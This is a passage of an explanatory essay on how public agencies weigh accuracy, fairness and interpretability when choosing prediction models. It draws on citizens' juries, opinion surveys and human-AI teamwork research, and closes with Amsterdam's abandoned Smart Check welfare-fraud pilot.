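| No model dominates another | E finds fewer families than B and is less fair | dominance |
| The differences exceed the noise | B finds one family more than D | more data |
| The agency cannot reasonably avoid the sacrifice | eight more places would make up B's shortfall | more resources |

The agency should check the measures first because a bad label distorts both accuracy and fairness. Chor and colleagues warn that a programme judged only by whether children stay in their placements might delay a move that a child needs. They add that heavy policing can produce more hotline calls from a neighbourhood without more abuse. Stakeholders who compare models on such records would be weighing the wrong quantities. If no better measure exists, they should first ask whether the agency ought to use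 a model at all.

If the law clearly bans a model, an agency can't choose it, whatever stakeholders think. But the law may settle less than the agency hopes. Some legal tests depend on whether a disadvantage to one group is justified, so officials may have to make a value judgement to apply them.

Waiting for more data is not always worthwhile. At the current level of noise, the developers would need about 15 test periods to clearly detect a one-family gap between B and D, and they have only six. With a test every three months, they would have to wait more than two years, and families would go without a better list in the meantime. Stakeholders could reasonably treat B and D as tied on accuracy, and also on the recall ratio, where the gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. D would then dominate B, because only D is readable. Deciding that a gap is too small to matter is also a value judgement,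 but people with very different priorities may easily agree on it.

The choice between A and B is different. A found more families than B in every test period, so the difference in accuracy is not due to chance. The recall ratio is noisier, but chance typically shifts a six-test average by only about 0.07, so the gap of 0.20 is probably real too. If the label is sound, both models are lawful and the agency can't pay for more places, stakeholders have to decide whether the fairer list is worth finding four fewer families, because further analysis can't settle that.

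## What do people choose when they are shown the trade-off, and who should be asked?

An agency that needs a value judgement to choose between models A and B can ask people which they prefer. Researchers have put similar choices to jurors, people recruited online and benefit claimants. The answers vary with the service, the wording of the question and who is asked.

### Two juries on accuracy and explanations

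A citizens' jury is a small group, picked to resemble the population, whose members hear expert witnesses over several days, discuss a policy question and then vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how two juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, weighed the accuracy of AI systems against explanations of the systems' decisions.

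Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers picked the jurors from 451 applicants to match the English population roughly in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and in how comfortable they were with automated decisions. According to the Jefferson Center, an American organisation that helped to run the juries, jurors first learned about AI and data protection law, then heard two experts argue for opposite priorities. They went on to discuss four scenarios, each with the same three options:

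- System A was less accurate than a human expert but came with a full explanation.
- System B was as accurate as an expert, and people could see which factors mattered but not how.
- System C was more accurate than an expert but came with almost no explanation.

| Decision | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
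| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
| Charging an offender or offering rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

In the kidney scenario, jurors thought it was more important for patients to know they had a match than to know why. A rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could use one in rehabilitation. Jurors also doubted that every job has one best candidate, so they saw less value in extra accuracy in hiring. Outside healthcare, they worried more about biased records and thought explanations would help people find and challenge the bias.

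These reasons may apply to other services better than the percentages do. A parent under investigation can use an explanation to correct a record or contest a decision, like the offender in the jury's scenario. A family offered extra support may care less about why the agency chose them.

The votes don't show how much accuracy jurors would give up for an explanation. The organisers invented the accuracy levels to offer clear choices, whereas a real agency may find that a readable model is almost as accurate as an opaque one. The witnesses may also have influenced the results. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient and a worker who supports stroke patients. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a job applicant or an offender. The sample of 36 people was also small. After the same programme, Coventry's jurors gave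 system B 14 of their 18 votes on recruitment, while Manchester's split evenly between the three systems.

Surveys that ask only whether explanations matter can be misleading. In one that van der Veer's team cites, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but they weren't asked whether they would give up accuracy for it. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about explanations both with and without this trade-off, across seven studies with 2,475 participants. People rated explanations as most important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, but in the same conditions they put accuracy first if explanations came at its expense. This fits the juries' votes on strokes and kidneys but not their vote on criminal justice. The jurors had days to consider what an offender could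 do with an explanation, which may partly explain the difference.

### Who gets a free ride to court?

In the United States, people who miss a court date can be arrested and jailed, and some miss it because they have no transport. A county could pay for rides. But if Black residents live further from the courthouse, their rides cost more, so the policy that gets the most people to court gives Black residents fewer rides.

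In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) described this problem to 136 Americans and showed them a chart of possible policies. The sample matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. The vast majority were willing to get fewer people to court so that more rides went to Black residents. Half the residents of the imaginary county were Black, and Democrats and Republicans both gave them about half the rides on average, but answers varied widely within each party.

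*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate poll of 144 people with similar results. Only 19% chose the policy that got the most people to court. The most popular choice divided the rides in proportion to the population, and many respondents wanted to give Black residents more than a proportional share.

In the simulation on which the second poll was modelled, the most efficient policy got 730 more people to court and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides got 710 more people to court, less than 3% below the most efficient policy. The invented agency would lose more than 6% of its correct choices by moving from model A to model B, so the polls can't show that the public would support that larger loss.

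### Advertising food stamps in Spanish

Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, asked about a larger sacrifice. They worked with GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food stamps and finds many applicants through Google advertisements. In San Diego County, 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish, but Spanish speakers cost more to reach and made up only about 7% of the applicants who came through the advertisements.

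The researchers ran advertisements in English and Spanish to measure the trade-off. In one of their two estimates, spending the whole daily budget on English advertisements brought in 36 English speakers and 3 Spanish speakers a day. Spending it all on Spanish advertisements brought in 7 English speakers and 13 Spanish speakers. If results change in proportion to spending, as the researchers assume, a mix that raised the share of Spanish speakers to 23% would bring in about 31 applicants a day, compared with 39 from English advertisements alone. GetCalFresh would gain about four Spanish speakers a day and lose about twelve English speakers.

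They then asked 1,532 Democrats and Republicans to compare six ways of dividing the budget, two at a time. Some saw options based on real costs, and others saw invented costs. With the real costs, 26–27% of Democrats and 46–48% of Republicans preferred the option with the most applicants, after adjustment to match the US population. Some of the Republican support may reflect a preference for English speakers rather than for efficiency. When the researchers reversed the costs, so that helping English speakers meant fewer applicants overall, Republicans were still more likely than Democrats to favour English speakers.

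Many respondents preferred a mix between the two extremes. This is evidence against fixed weights, because the six options lie on a straight line, and fixed weights would favour one end or make all six equally good. Respondents saw only two options at a time, so a general liking for compromises is a less likely explanation than it would be if they had seen all six at once.

The wording of the question changed the answer. When the researchers asked whether to recruit one Spanish speaker or several English speakers, most people in both parties chose the English speakers. Koenecke's team argues that people care about the make-up of the whole group, which this question doesn't capture. Some respondents also faced a different trade-off. In the estimate above, each extra Spanish speaker means about three fewer English speakers, but the direct question asked that part of the sample to choose between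 one Spanish speaker and six English speakers. Some people may have been willing to give up three English speakers but not six.

GetCalFresh later changed its advertising budget to recruit more Spanish speakers, roughly in proportion to their share of people in poverty. But the survey was in English and did not specifically seek out food stamp recipients, so it mainly shows what other Americans think the service should do for recipients.

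Other work gives less support to fairness. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants chose between four combinations of bias and inaccuracy. For decisions about prison, mortgages and insurance, they picked "High bias; No Inaccuracy" significantly more often than chance. For decisions about jobs, no option was a clear favourite. These labels are much more abstract than a count of people who get to court, and some participants may have assumed that a system with no inaccuracy can't treat anyone wrongly. Meier's *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (2023) concludes that people generally judge public programmes intuitively, without working through explicit trade-offs, and that how they get information is likely to affect how well they judge. An agency should therefore show people what each model would do and ask the question in more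 than one way. If the answers conflict, it shouldn't treat any of them as a settled preference.

### Benefit claimants and everyone else

These surveys mostly asked people to judge a service they did not use. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared people who claim benefits with people who don't. Participants read about AI systems that would decide claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more of them. For each system, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

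In the United States, where the usual wait in the scenario was eight weeks, participants accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. In Britain, where the usual wait was four weeks, they accepted 5 points more. The two rates are almost the same when the time saved is measured as a share of the usual wait, at about 0.2 points for every 1% saved.

Claimants answered differently from everyone else, which the averages don't show. The researchers also asked some participants to answer as a member of the other group would.

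| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| How much lower claimants rated AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Non-claimants' overestimate of claimants' ratings | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Claimants' underestimate of non-claimants' ratings | 4.8 points | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI. In Britain, they did so even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses, though the payment was small, at most 60p on top of £1.60. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits, knew claimants or expected to claim in future did not guess detectably better. The study did not test caseworkers, but it gives an agency reason to check caseworkers' impressions of what families want against what families say.

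A third study, of 800 Americans, helps to explain the difference. Participants chose between pairs of AI systems, so a general preference for human officials could not affect the result. Claimants and non-claimants cared about wrongful rejections to a similar degree, but claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. An official might assume that people waiting for money want a quick decision above all, and so choose a faster system than claimants would.

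The differences are modest, about six points on a 100-point scale, and the study concerned speed and errors rather than fairness between groups. But they matter when an agency uses a poll. If claimants make up 20% of the sample and rate AI 5.9 points lower than non-claimants, the overall average is 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'. Dong warns policymakers in the Max Planck Society's research summary, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), against assuming that the average opinion represents everyone with a stake. The agency can avoid this mistake by reporting each group's answers separately and recruiting enough claimants to measure their views reliably.

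### When the option people want is missing

Asking the right people doesn't help if the agency offers them only poor options. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) makes this objection using San Francisco's public schools. From 2011, families could rank any of the district's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy as many of their preferences as possible. The district hoped this would make classrooms more diverse and give children more equal access to good schools. By 2018, it had seen so little progress that it voted to redesign the system.

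Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and studied the district's documents. They argue that the rankings partly reflected existing inequality. Families needed time to visit schools and search through disorganised information. Those without a car could not consider schools that had no bus route. Better-off white parents said their friends strongly preferred a few "best" schools, which often had more white and well-off pupils. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

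A council of African American parents asked the district to create good programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children would not have to leave their communities to attend a good school. Parents could not make that request by ranking existing schools. Similarly, families comparing models A to D can't use their vote to ask for more places, a different kind of help or no scoring at all.

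The case is less damaging to a vote on prediction models than it first appears. San Francisco's parents said what they wanted for their own children, and the algorithm combined those requests. Someone who chooses between A and B, like the respondents in the court polls, is judging a policy for everybody and can take segregation or unequal access into account. Robertson and Salehi also accept that preferences can be useful, especially for building trust among people with fairly equal power and resources. One improvement they suggest is letting families state weights for features such as distance from home, after public discussion of which features to include.

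They also give an example in which measuring the trade-offs helped. In 2014, a researcher showed San Francisco officials simulations of a plan to give local children priority over children from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulations indicated that the plan would make access less equal, and officials rejected it. But the families had no comparable tool for testing their own ideas.

An agency can partly meet the objection by letting people add options. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, tried this with 517 people, most of whom found the study on a music website. Participants made up to eight decisions about a model that predicts whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance, and for each one they could suggest an alternative to the listed answers. A few wrote detailed suggestions. People who said they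 knew more about AI were more likely to suggest an alternative when choosing a fairness measure. A blank box may therefore give most influence to people who already feel confident, so an agency that wants ideas from other families will probably have to talk to them directly.

The study also shows why a popular choice should not bind an agency automatically. Participants were almost evenly split on whether to compare racial groups by recall or by precision, so a vote would not have given developers a clear instruction. About half wanted to train the model on records from every racial group, but the second most popular answer was to use only white people's records. Still, the public did not choose badly overall, since the most popular combination of choices came close to the Pareto front when the researchers trained all 16,352 possible models.

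Delaying the choice to look for better options can also harm people. During the delay, the invented agency finds 30 families in need using its waiting list, instead of the 55 to 62 it would find using the models. It could adopt one of the models for a fixed period and use that time to examine the missing options. But if families object to being scored at all, the agency would override their objection even by using a model temporarily.

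### Polls, juries, panels and elected officials

The ways of asking people differ in what they can learn, whom they represent and whether anyone has to act on the answer.

| Who answers | Information | Representativeness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll respondents | a few minutes with a chart or short text | can match the population, but may include few affected people | advisory |
| Citizens' jury | several days with witnesses and discussion | a small cross-section of the public | advisory, unless officials commit to the result |
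| Panel of affected people | experience of the service, though members may need help with the figures | can include groups that a poll would miss, but active members may not be typical | advisory, unless the agency gives it a veto |
| Elected officials | briefings from staff, alongside many other duties | chosen by voters, who may include few of the people affected | can make binding decisions, and voters can remove them |

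Polls are the cheapest way to ask people. Dong's team paid its British participants £1.60 each, while the juries' organisers paid each juror £500 plus £25 in expenses, or £18,900 for 36 people before other costs. A poll can also measure differences between groups, which a jury of 18 can't do reliably. But poll respondents can't question a witness or ask why a cheaper or fairer option is missing. With more time, jurors could explain why they wanted different systems for kidneys and criminal charges, and an agency can examine those reasons even if it doubts the exact vote.

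Giving participants more information can also give whoever provides it more influence over them. The British juries had a three-member oversight panel to check the materials for bias, and the researchers who analysed the discussions did not help run the juries. Despite these precautions, the difference in witnesses between the medical and other scenarios remained. An agency that runs its own jury has more reason to favour a particular result, so it should let someone outside the agency choose the witnesses and include people the model would score.

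A panel of affected people, such as Amsterdam's Participation Council, can point out harms neither the public nor the developers would expect. It is also the most direct protection against the kind of mistake non-claimants made. But people who have time to attend meetings may differ from those who don't, and families the current service has missed may be the hardest to recruit. The agency could use the panel to find out which questions matter, then survey a larger sample of claimants to see how widely others share its views.

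Elected officials have the clearest right to settle a public dispute, but none of these studies asked them to choose, and they may not understand claimants any better than other non-claimants do. People who are consulted may not influence the decision. Britain's data protection regulator, which had helped to commission the juries, drew on their findings in its guidance, but the jurors could not require it to follow their votes. An agency should tell participants before they begin who will make the decision and whether their answers could change it.

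### Whose judgement should count when groups disagree?

The evidence gives an agency good reason to ask affected people directly. Their answers should count for more than other people's guesses on questions such as how much a wrongful rejection or a delay would hurt them. But claimants aren't entitled to the final say on every trade-off, because taxpayers pay for the service and other people may need the same places. Chohlas-Wood's team calls the preferences in its court poll only one input into a complex decision, and says that even identifying the relevant stakeholders is difficult.

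Affected people can also disagree with one another. In the invented example, model A finds 40 families in need in the comparison group and 22 in the disadvantaged group. Model B would find about 33.5 and 24.5 on average. Changing from A to B would help two or three more families in the disadvantaged group and leave out six or seven more in the comparison group. Two panels representing families in need could therefore give very different answers if each were drawn mostly from a different group.

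A simple majority vote would let the larger group decide, and letting the disadvantaged group make every decision would ignore the families who lose a place. Once the agency has settled what facts it can, the groups may still disagree about how much equal treatment is worth. If they do, officials with legal authority should decide after seeing each group's answers separately. A public poll can help them judge how much the wider community would sacrifice for fairness, but it can't show that the people who bear the loss have agreed to it.

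## Can a trade-off between models misrepresent the conflict between values?

The jurors and poll respondents had to take the figures for each option as given. Officials choosing between models A and B are in the same position. The finding that B identifies four fewer families comes from testing both models on past records. The effect on families also depends on whether those records identify need correctly, what caseworkers do with the list, and how people and agencies respond over time.

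In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) argues that a trade-off between two properties of a model need not be a trade-off between the values they stand for. Fazelpour accepts the mathematical point that an agency choosing only among fair or interpretable models can't get higher accuracy on a given set of records than one choosing among all models. But Fazelpour argues that it is a mistake to assume that lower accuracy on those records means worse decisions, or that a better fairness score means fairer treatment.

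Many researchers divide their work as if that assumption were true. Technical experts map the Pareto front, and philosophers, officials or the public then say which point on it they prefer. Chor and colleagues' proposal is partly open to this criticism. They recommend a field trial, but only after stakeholders have picked a model, so the trial can't show whether a rejected model would have worked better when staff used it.

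### When the predicted outcome is a poor proxy

Agencies often can't observe the outcome they care about, so they predict a proxy, something in the records that should track it. Fazelpour's main example is an American health care algorithm that used spending on patients as a proxy for their need for care. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, partly because of existing injustices.

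This can distort a trade-off. Suppose a programme has 100 places, and its developers count the choice of a patient as correct if the patient went on to have high health spending. Suppose also that every patient with high spending is seriously ill, but so are half of the patients in the disadvantaged group who were counted as wrong choices, and that these patients had low spending only because they got little care.

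| | Most accurate model | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group: places | 70 | 50 |
| Comparison group: high spending | 58 | 42 |
| Disadvantaged group: places | 30 | 50 |
| Disadvantaged group: high spending | 22 | 30 |
| Correct choices, judged by spending | 80 | 72 |
| Ill patients with low spending | 4 | 10 |
| Correct choices, judged by illness | 84 | 82 |

The fairer model makes eight fewer correct choices when judged by spending, but only two fewer when judged by illness. If three quarters of the disadvantaged patients counted as wrong choices by spending were in fact ill, the fairer model would be more accurate, by 87 correct choices to 86. Stakeholders debating whether fairness was worth eight patients would be debating a loss that was mostly or entirely an error in the data.

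Fazelpour therefore recommends treating a trade-off as a reason to check how the developers defined and recorded the outcome. But the agency can't assume the loss is an illusion. It would have to examine a sample of the patients counted as "wrong" choices to find out how many were ill, and it could find very few.

Measures of interpretability can be poor proxies too. People usually want a readable model so that they can trust it, catch its mistakes or contest its results. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions after seeing that they came from a simple decision tree. An agency that chose the scorecard D to win caseworkers' trust could lose a correct choice without gaining any trust.

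### How a less accurate model can lead to better decisions

Many public agencies use models to advise staff who make the final decision. What matters then is the quality of those decisions, which depends only partly on the model's accuracy. A model that is right mainly where staff would have been right anyway does little to improve their decisions.

Suppose staff have to make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. They are sure about 600 of them, follow their own judgement on those, and get 570 right. They are unsure about the other 400 and would get 240 of those right without advice. The agency can give them advice from model X or model Y.

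| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where staff are sure (600 cases) | 540 | 450 |
| Correct where staff are unsure (400 cases) | 280 | 320 |
| Accuracy of the model | 82% | 77% |
| Correct final decisions, if staff take the advice whenever they are unsure | 850 | 890 |

Y is five percentage points less accurate, but it leads to 40 more correct decisions because its mistakes fall mostly where staff ignore it.

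Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, turned this idea into a method for training models. In their set-up, a person either accepts the model's recommendation or solves the case alone, which takes effort. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case costs a further λ. If the person is right with probability a when working alone, a rational person accepts the recommendation when the model's confidence is at least

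a − λ/(1 + β).

In the main experiments, the person always solved cases correctly. A mistake reduced the team's payoff by 1 and having the person solve a case reduced it by 0.5, so the person accepted any recommendation with a model confidence of at least 75%. The researchers trained models to maximise the team's payoff instead of their own accuracy. On an artificial dataset built to show the effect, this lowered a simple linear model's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's payoff from 0.59 to 0.65 per case.

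On real data, the payoff calculated from the models' predicted probabilities usually rose, but the payoff calculated from actual outcomes fell on all four datasets. On the credit risk and reoffending data, it fell to exactly 0.50, which is what a person gets by solving every case alone. The new models' confidence had apparently become so low that nobody would have used their predictions.

Staff may also stop listening to a model that often contradicts them. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that people follow their own judgement when they feel confident, and otherwise follow the model with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them when they are confident. If the models' mistakes are unrelated to the staff's, X agrees with staff in 86% of the cases they feel confident about and Y in only 72.5%. Staff would then follow Y's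 advice less often than X's, and Y's lead would shrink from 40 correct decisions to about 24 (868 against 844).

Amin and colleagues propose training two models and switching between them. One agrees with people where they are confident, and the other is accurate where they are not. Each is less accurate than a standard model, but together they raised the accuracy of final decisions by up to 9%. This result comes from simulations and a benchmark built on people's recorded accuracy and confidence in judging images, so it depends on whether people treat advice as the researchers assume. Amin and colleagues also note that people and AI working together routinely do worse than whichever of them is better would do alone.

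Fazelpour makes a similar argument for readable models. Caseworkers who understand how a model reaches its scores may be better at combining those scores with what they know about a family. But some explanations make experts rely on a model more and check it less. An agency could find out which effect is stronger by giving some caseworkers scorecard D and others model B, and comparing their decisions.

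Fairness can also change between the model and the decision. If caseworkers override the list more often for one group, they can turn an equal list into unequal decisions, or they can offset a bias in the model. Model B's recall ratio of 0.80 therefore describes the list caseworkers receive, and the ratio among families who get help may be higher or lower.

### Effects that appear later

A test on past records also leaves out the effects of decisions. Fazelpour gives the example of a lender that approves more applicants from a disadvantaged group to make approvals more equal. If some of them can't repay, the defaults damage their credit records and make later loans harder to get. Fairness improves at first, but the gap between the groups may later widen.

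Accepting a less accurate model can also lead to better results later. When developers update a model, it may become more accurate overall but worse on cases where staff had learned to rely on it. Staff may then make more mistakes or stop using it. An agency might do better with a less accurate update that behaves as its staff expect. Readable models may have a similar advantage, because developers can see their flaws and improve them over time.

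### Conflicts that remain

Fazelpour does not claim that better design removes every conflict. Whether the extra loans are worth a wider credit gap, for instance, still depends on people's values. Some solutions also create new conflicts. Involving more people can improve decisions but delay them. Defining the outcome precisely makes a model easier to check, but a vague term such as "good applicant" can leave room for discretion and help people with different priorities agree.

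Other conflicts would exist even with perfect measurements. If a programme has only 100 places, giving one to a family in the disadvantaged group means denying it to another family. Fairness measures also conflict with each other when groups have different rates of need, however well an agency records that need.

The agency also has to choose a model before it knows all the later effects, because families lose out while it keeps its waiting list. The unmeasured effects could make B's real loss smaller or larger than four families, so Fazelpour's argument is a reason to investigate the loss rather than ignore it. The same caution applies where the measured loss is close to zero, as in the four programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, because the researchers measured predictions and not what staff did with them.

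In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that algorithms can help society by letting people "precisely quantify trade-offs". They added that auditors must be able to examine the outcome, the features and the training goal. Fazelpour answers that even these checks leave out staff and changes over time. This is a fair objection to "precisely", but caseworkers' own decisions involve trade-offs that usually nobody has measured, so an imprecise figure may still be an improvement.

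### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced these questions when it tested Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, on real people. The city had reason to be careful because Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by journalists from three organisations. The authorities had used an algorithm to build risk profiles, and most of the parents were migrants or children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

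In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and can send a suspicious one to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. Payments may be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city started designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

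The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model designed to let people see how it reaches its scores. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 would go to the enforcement department. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the system's official description, one employee would then check whether the case deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

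The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which made the predicted outcome a doubtful proxy. The city gave its code to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, whose analysis *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the label was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could learn the same bias.

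The city also had to choose a fairness measure, and the first model looked different under each one.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged ÷ all who gave no cause | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

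Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but a flag was more often wrong for a Dutch applicant. The city decided to equalise the false positive share, the measure that the fairness tree recommends for a punitive programme when an agency wants to compare everyone in each group. The city wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

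### Correcting the first model

To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Investigating only the applications that both the model and a caseworker flagged might have offset some of these biases, but the city chose to correct the model.

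It did so by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases influenced the model more than others. Among the cases that deserved investigation, the developers gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among the cases that did not deserve investigation. This weakened the link between deserving investigation and features more common among migrants. Afterwards, the false positive share was almost the same for both groups. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

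On these figures, the city had a model that was readable, fairer by its chosen measure and more accurate than its staff. But the correction also widened the gap in the false discovery rate, which the chosen measure did not capture. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting increased this difference. The city had not included parenthood in its own bias analysis, so nobody could weigh the harm to parents against the benefit to migrants.

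### The Participation Council

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, had opposed the project before the city tested the first model for bias. City staff presented their plans to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council thought that treating characteristics such as age as signs of risk was discriminatory. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find a small share of irregular applications was disproportionate, and it objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

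The city removed age and other variables in response and carried on. Its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported it, because its members were so emotional about the benefit system. But the council's second objection was that the city would process everyone's data to find the fraudulent applications, which the council estimated at only about 3% of the total. This objection did not depend on emotion or on the choice of variables, since even a fairer or more accurate model would have had to process everyone's data.

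### The 2023 pilot

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, but the share that found something barely changed.

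One likely cause of the extra investigations was the cut-off score. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 applications deserve it, the model makes 350 correct flags and 150 wrong ones. If only 70 do, it makes 49 correct flags and 279 wrong ones. The city could have reduced this problem by raising the cut-off, but that would not necessarily have removed the new bias.

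Part of the new bias may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them. It would then have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If it had instead wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

In its final evaluation of the pilot, the city concluded that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model biased and no more effective than caseworkers. This disagreement is hard to resolve because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city couldn't compare the two methods on the same applicants. The city could have compared them by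 assigning applications at random to the model or to caseworkers.

The project team wanted about one more year to improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had advised the city, recommended ending the project because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024.

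### How far the case supports Fazelpour

Smart Check is good evidence that a measured trade-off can mislead. Before the pilot, the figures suggested that the city could have both fairness and accuracy, but afterwards it couldn't be confident that it had either. The label was a weak proxy, and the corrected model behaved differently on new applicants. The fairness correction may not have achieved its purpose either. Hilde Weerts, who wrote a report on such methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, notes in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that a model can meet a requirement for equal numbers in countless ways, many of which may not serve the reason for wanting equality. Reweighting made the false positive shares equal without establishing why the first model had flagged so many migrants.

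The case gives less support to Fazelpour's more hopeful claim that giving up some of one property can promote both values. The city's choice of an explainable model made the system easier for outsiders to examine, but there is no sign that it helped staff make better decisions.

Ordinary testing might also have caught some of the problems. Before the pilot, Amsterdam relied on one set of recent applications. Chor and colleagues recommend testing models over many periods, which could have shown that the bias was unstable. Predictions do sometimes hold up over time, as they did in the Allegheny County team's last check, but that list did not influence the county's decisions, so the check could not show how staff would use it. Amsterdam's experience shows that measured trade-offs can fail in live use, but one city is not enough to tell how often they do.

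An agency can allow for this by field-testing two or three models instead of one. If the invented agency tried models B and D with different caseworkers, it could choose between them based on which families actually got help.

### What belongs on the list of options?

The Participation Council wanted the city not to use a system like Smart Check at all, but the city treated its advice as comments on the design. An agency that takes such objections seriously has to compare "no model" with the other candidates. If privacy is one of the criteria, a model that processes more personal data than the current method cannot dominate it, however accurate the model is. Stakeholders then have to decide whether the model's benefits justify the loss of privacy.

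The case for using no model depends on the programme. For the invented agency, having no model would mean finding 30 families in need each month instead of 55 or more. In Amsterdam, it was doubtful that the model did better than caseworkers, and the people it selected were investigated, which could harm them.

Keeping the current method also has consequences. Amsterdam went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept because the concerns about layers of hidden bias apply to caseworkers too. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always said so. Her position was consistent, because the council could reject the model without defending the caseworkers.

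Random checks are another option. They give everyone who has done nothing wrong the same chance of a needless check, whatever their group. But if 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 of them and needlessly investigate about 970 other people. Adding a small number of random checks to the usual ones makes more sense, because they show what caseworkers miss and give developers records that don't depend on caseworkers' suspicions. Groot Wassink announced a pilot of this kind, meant to find out whether bias affects the checks, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council. The pilot would need to be large, because at the same 3% rate, 200 random checks would find only about six fraudulent applications, too few to compare groups.

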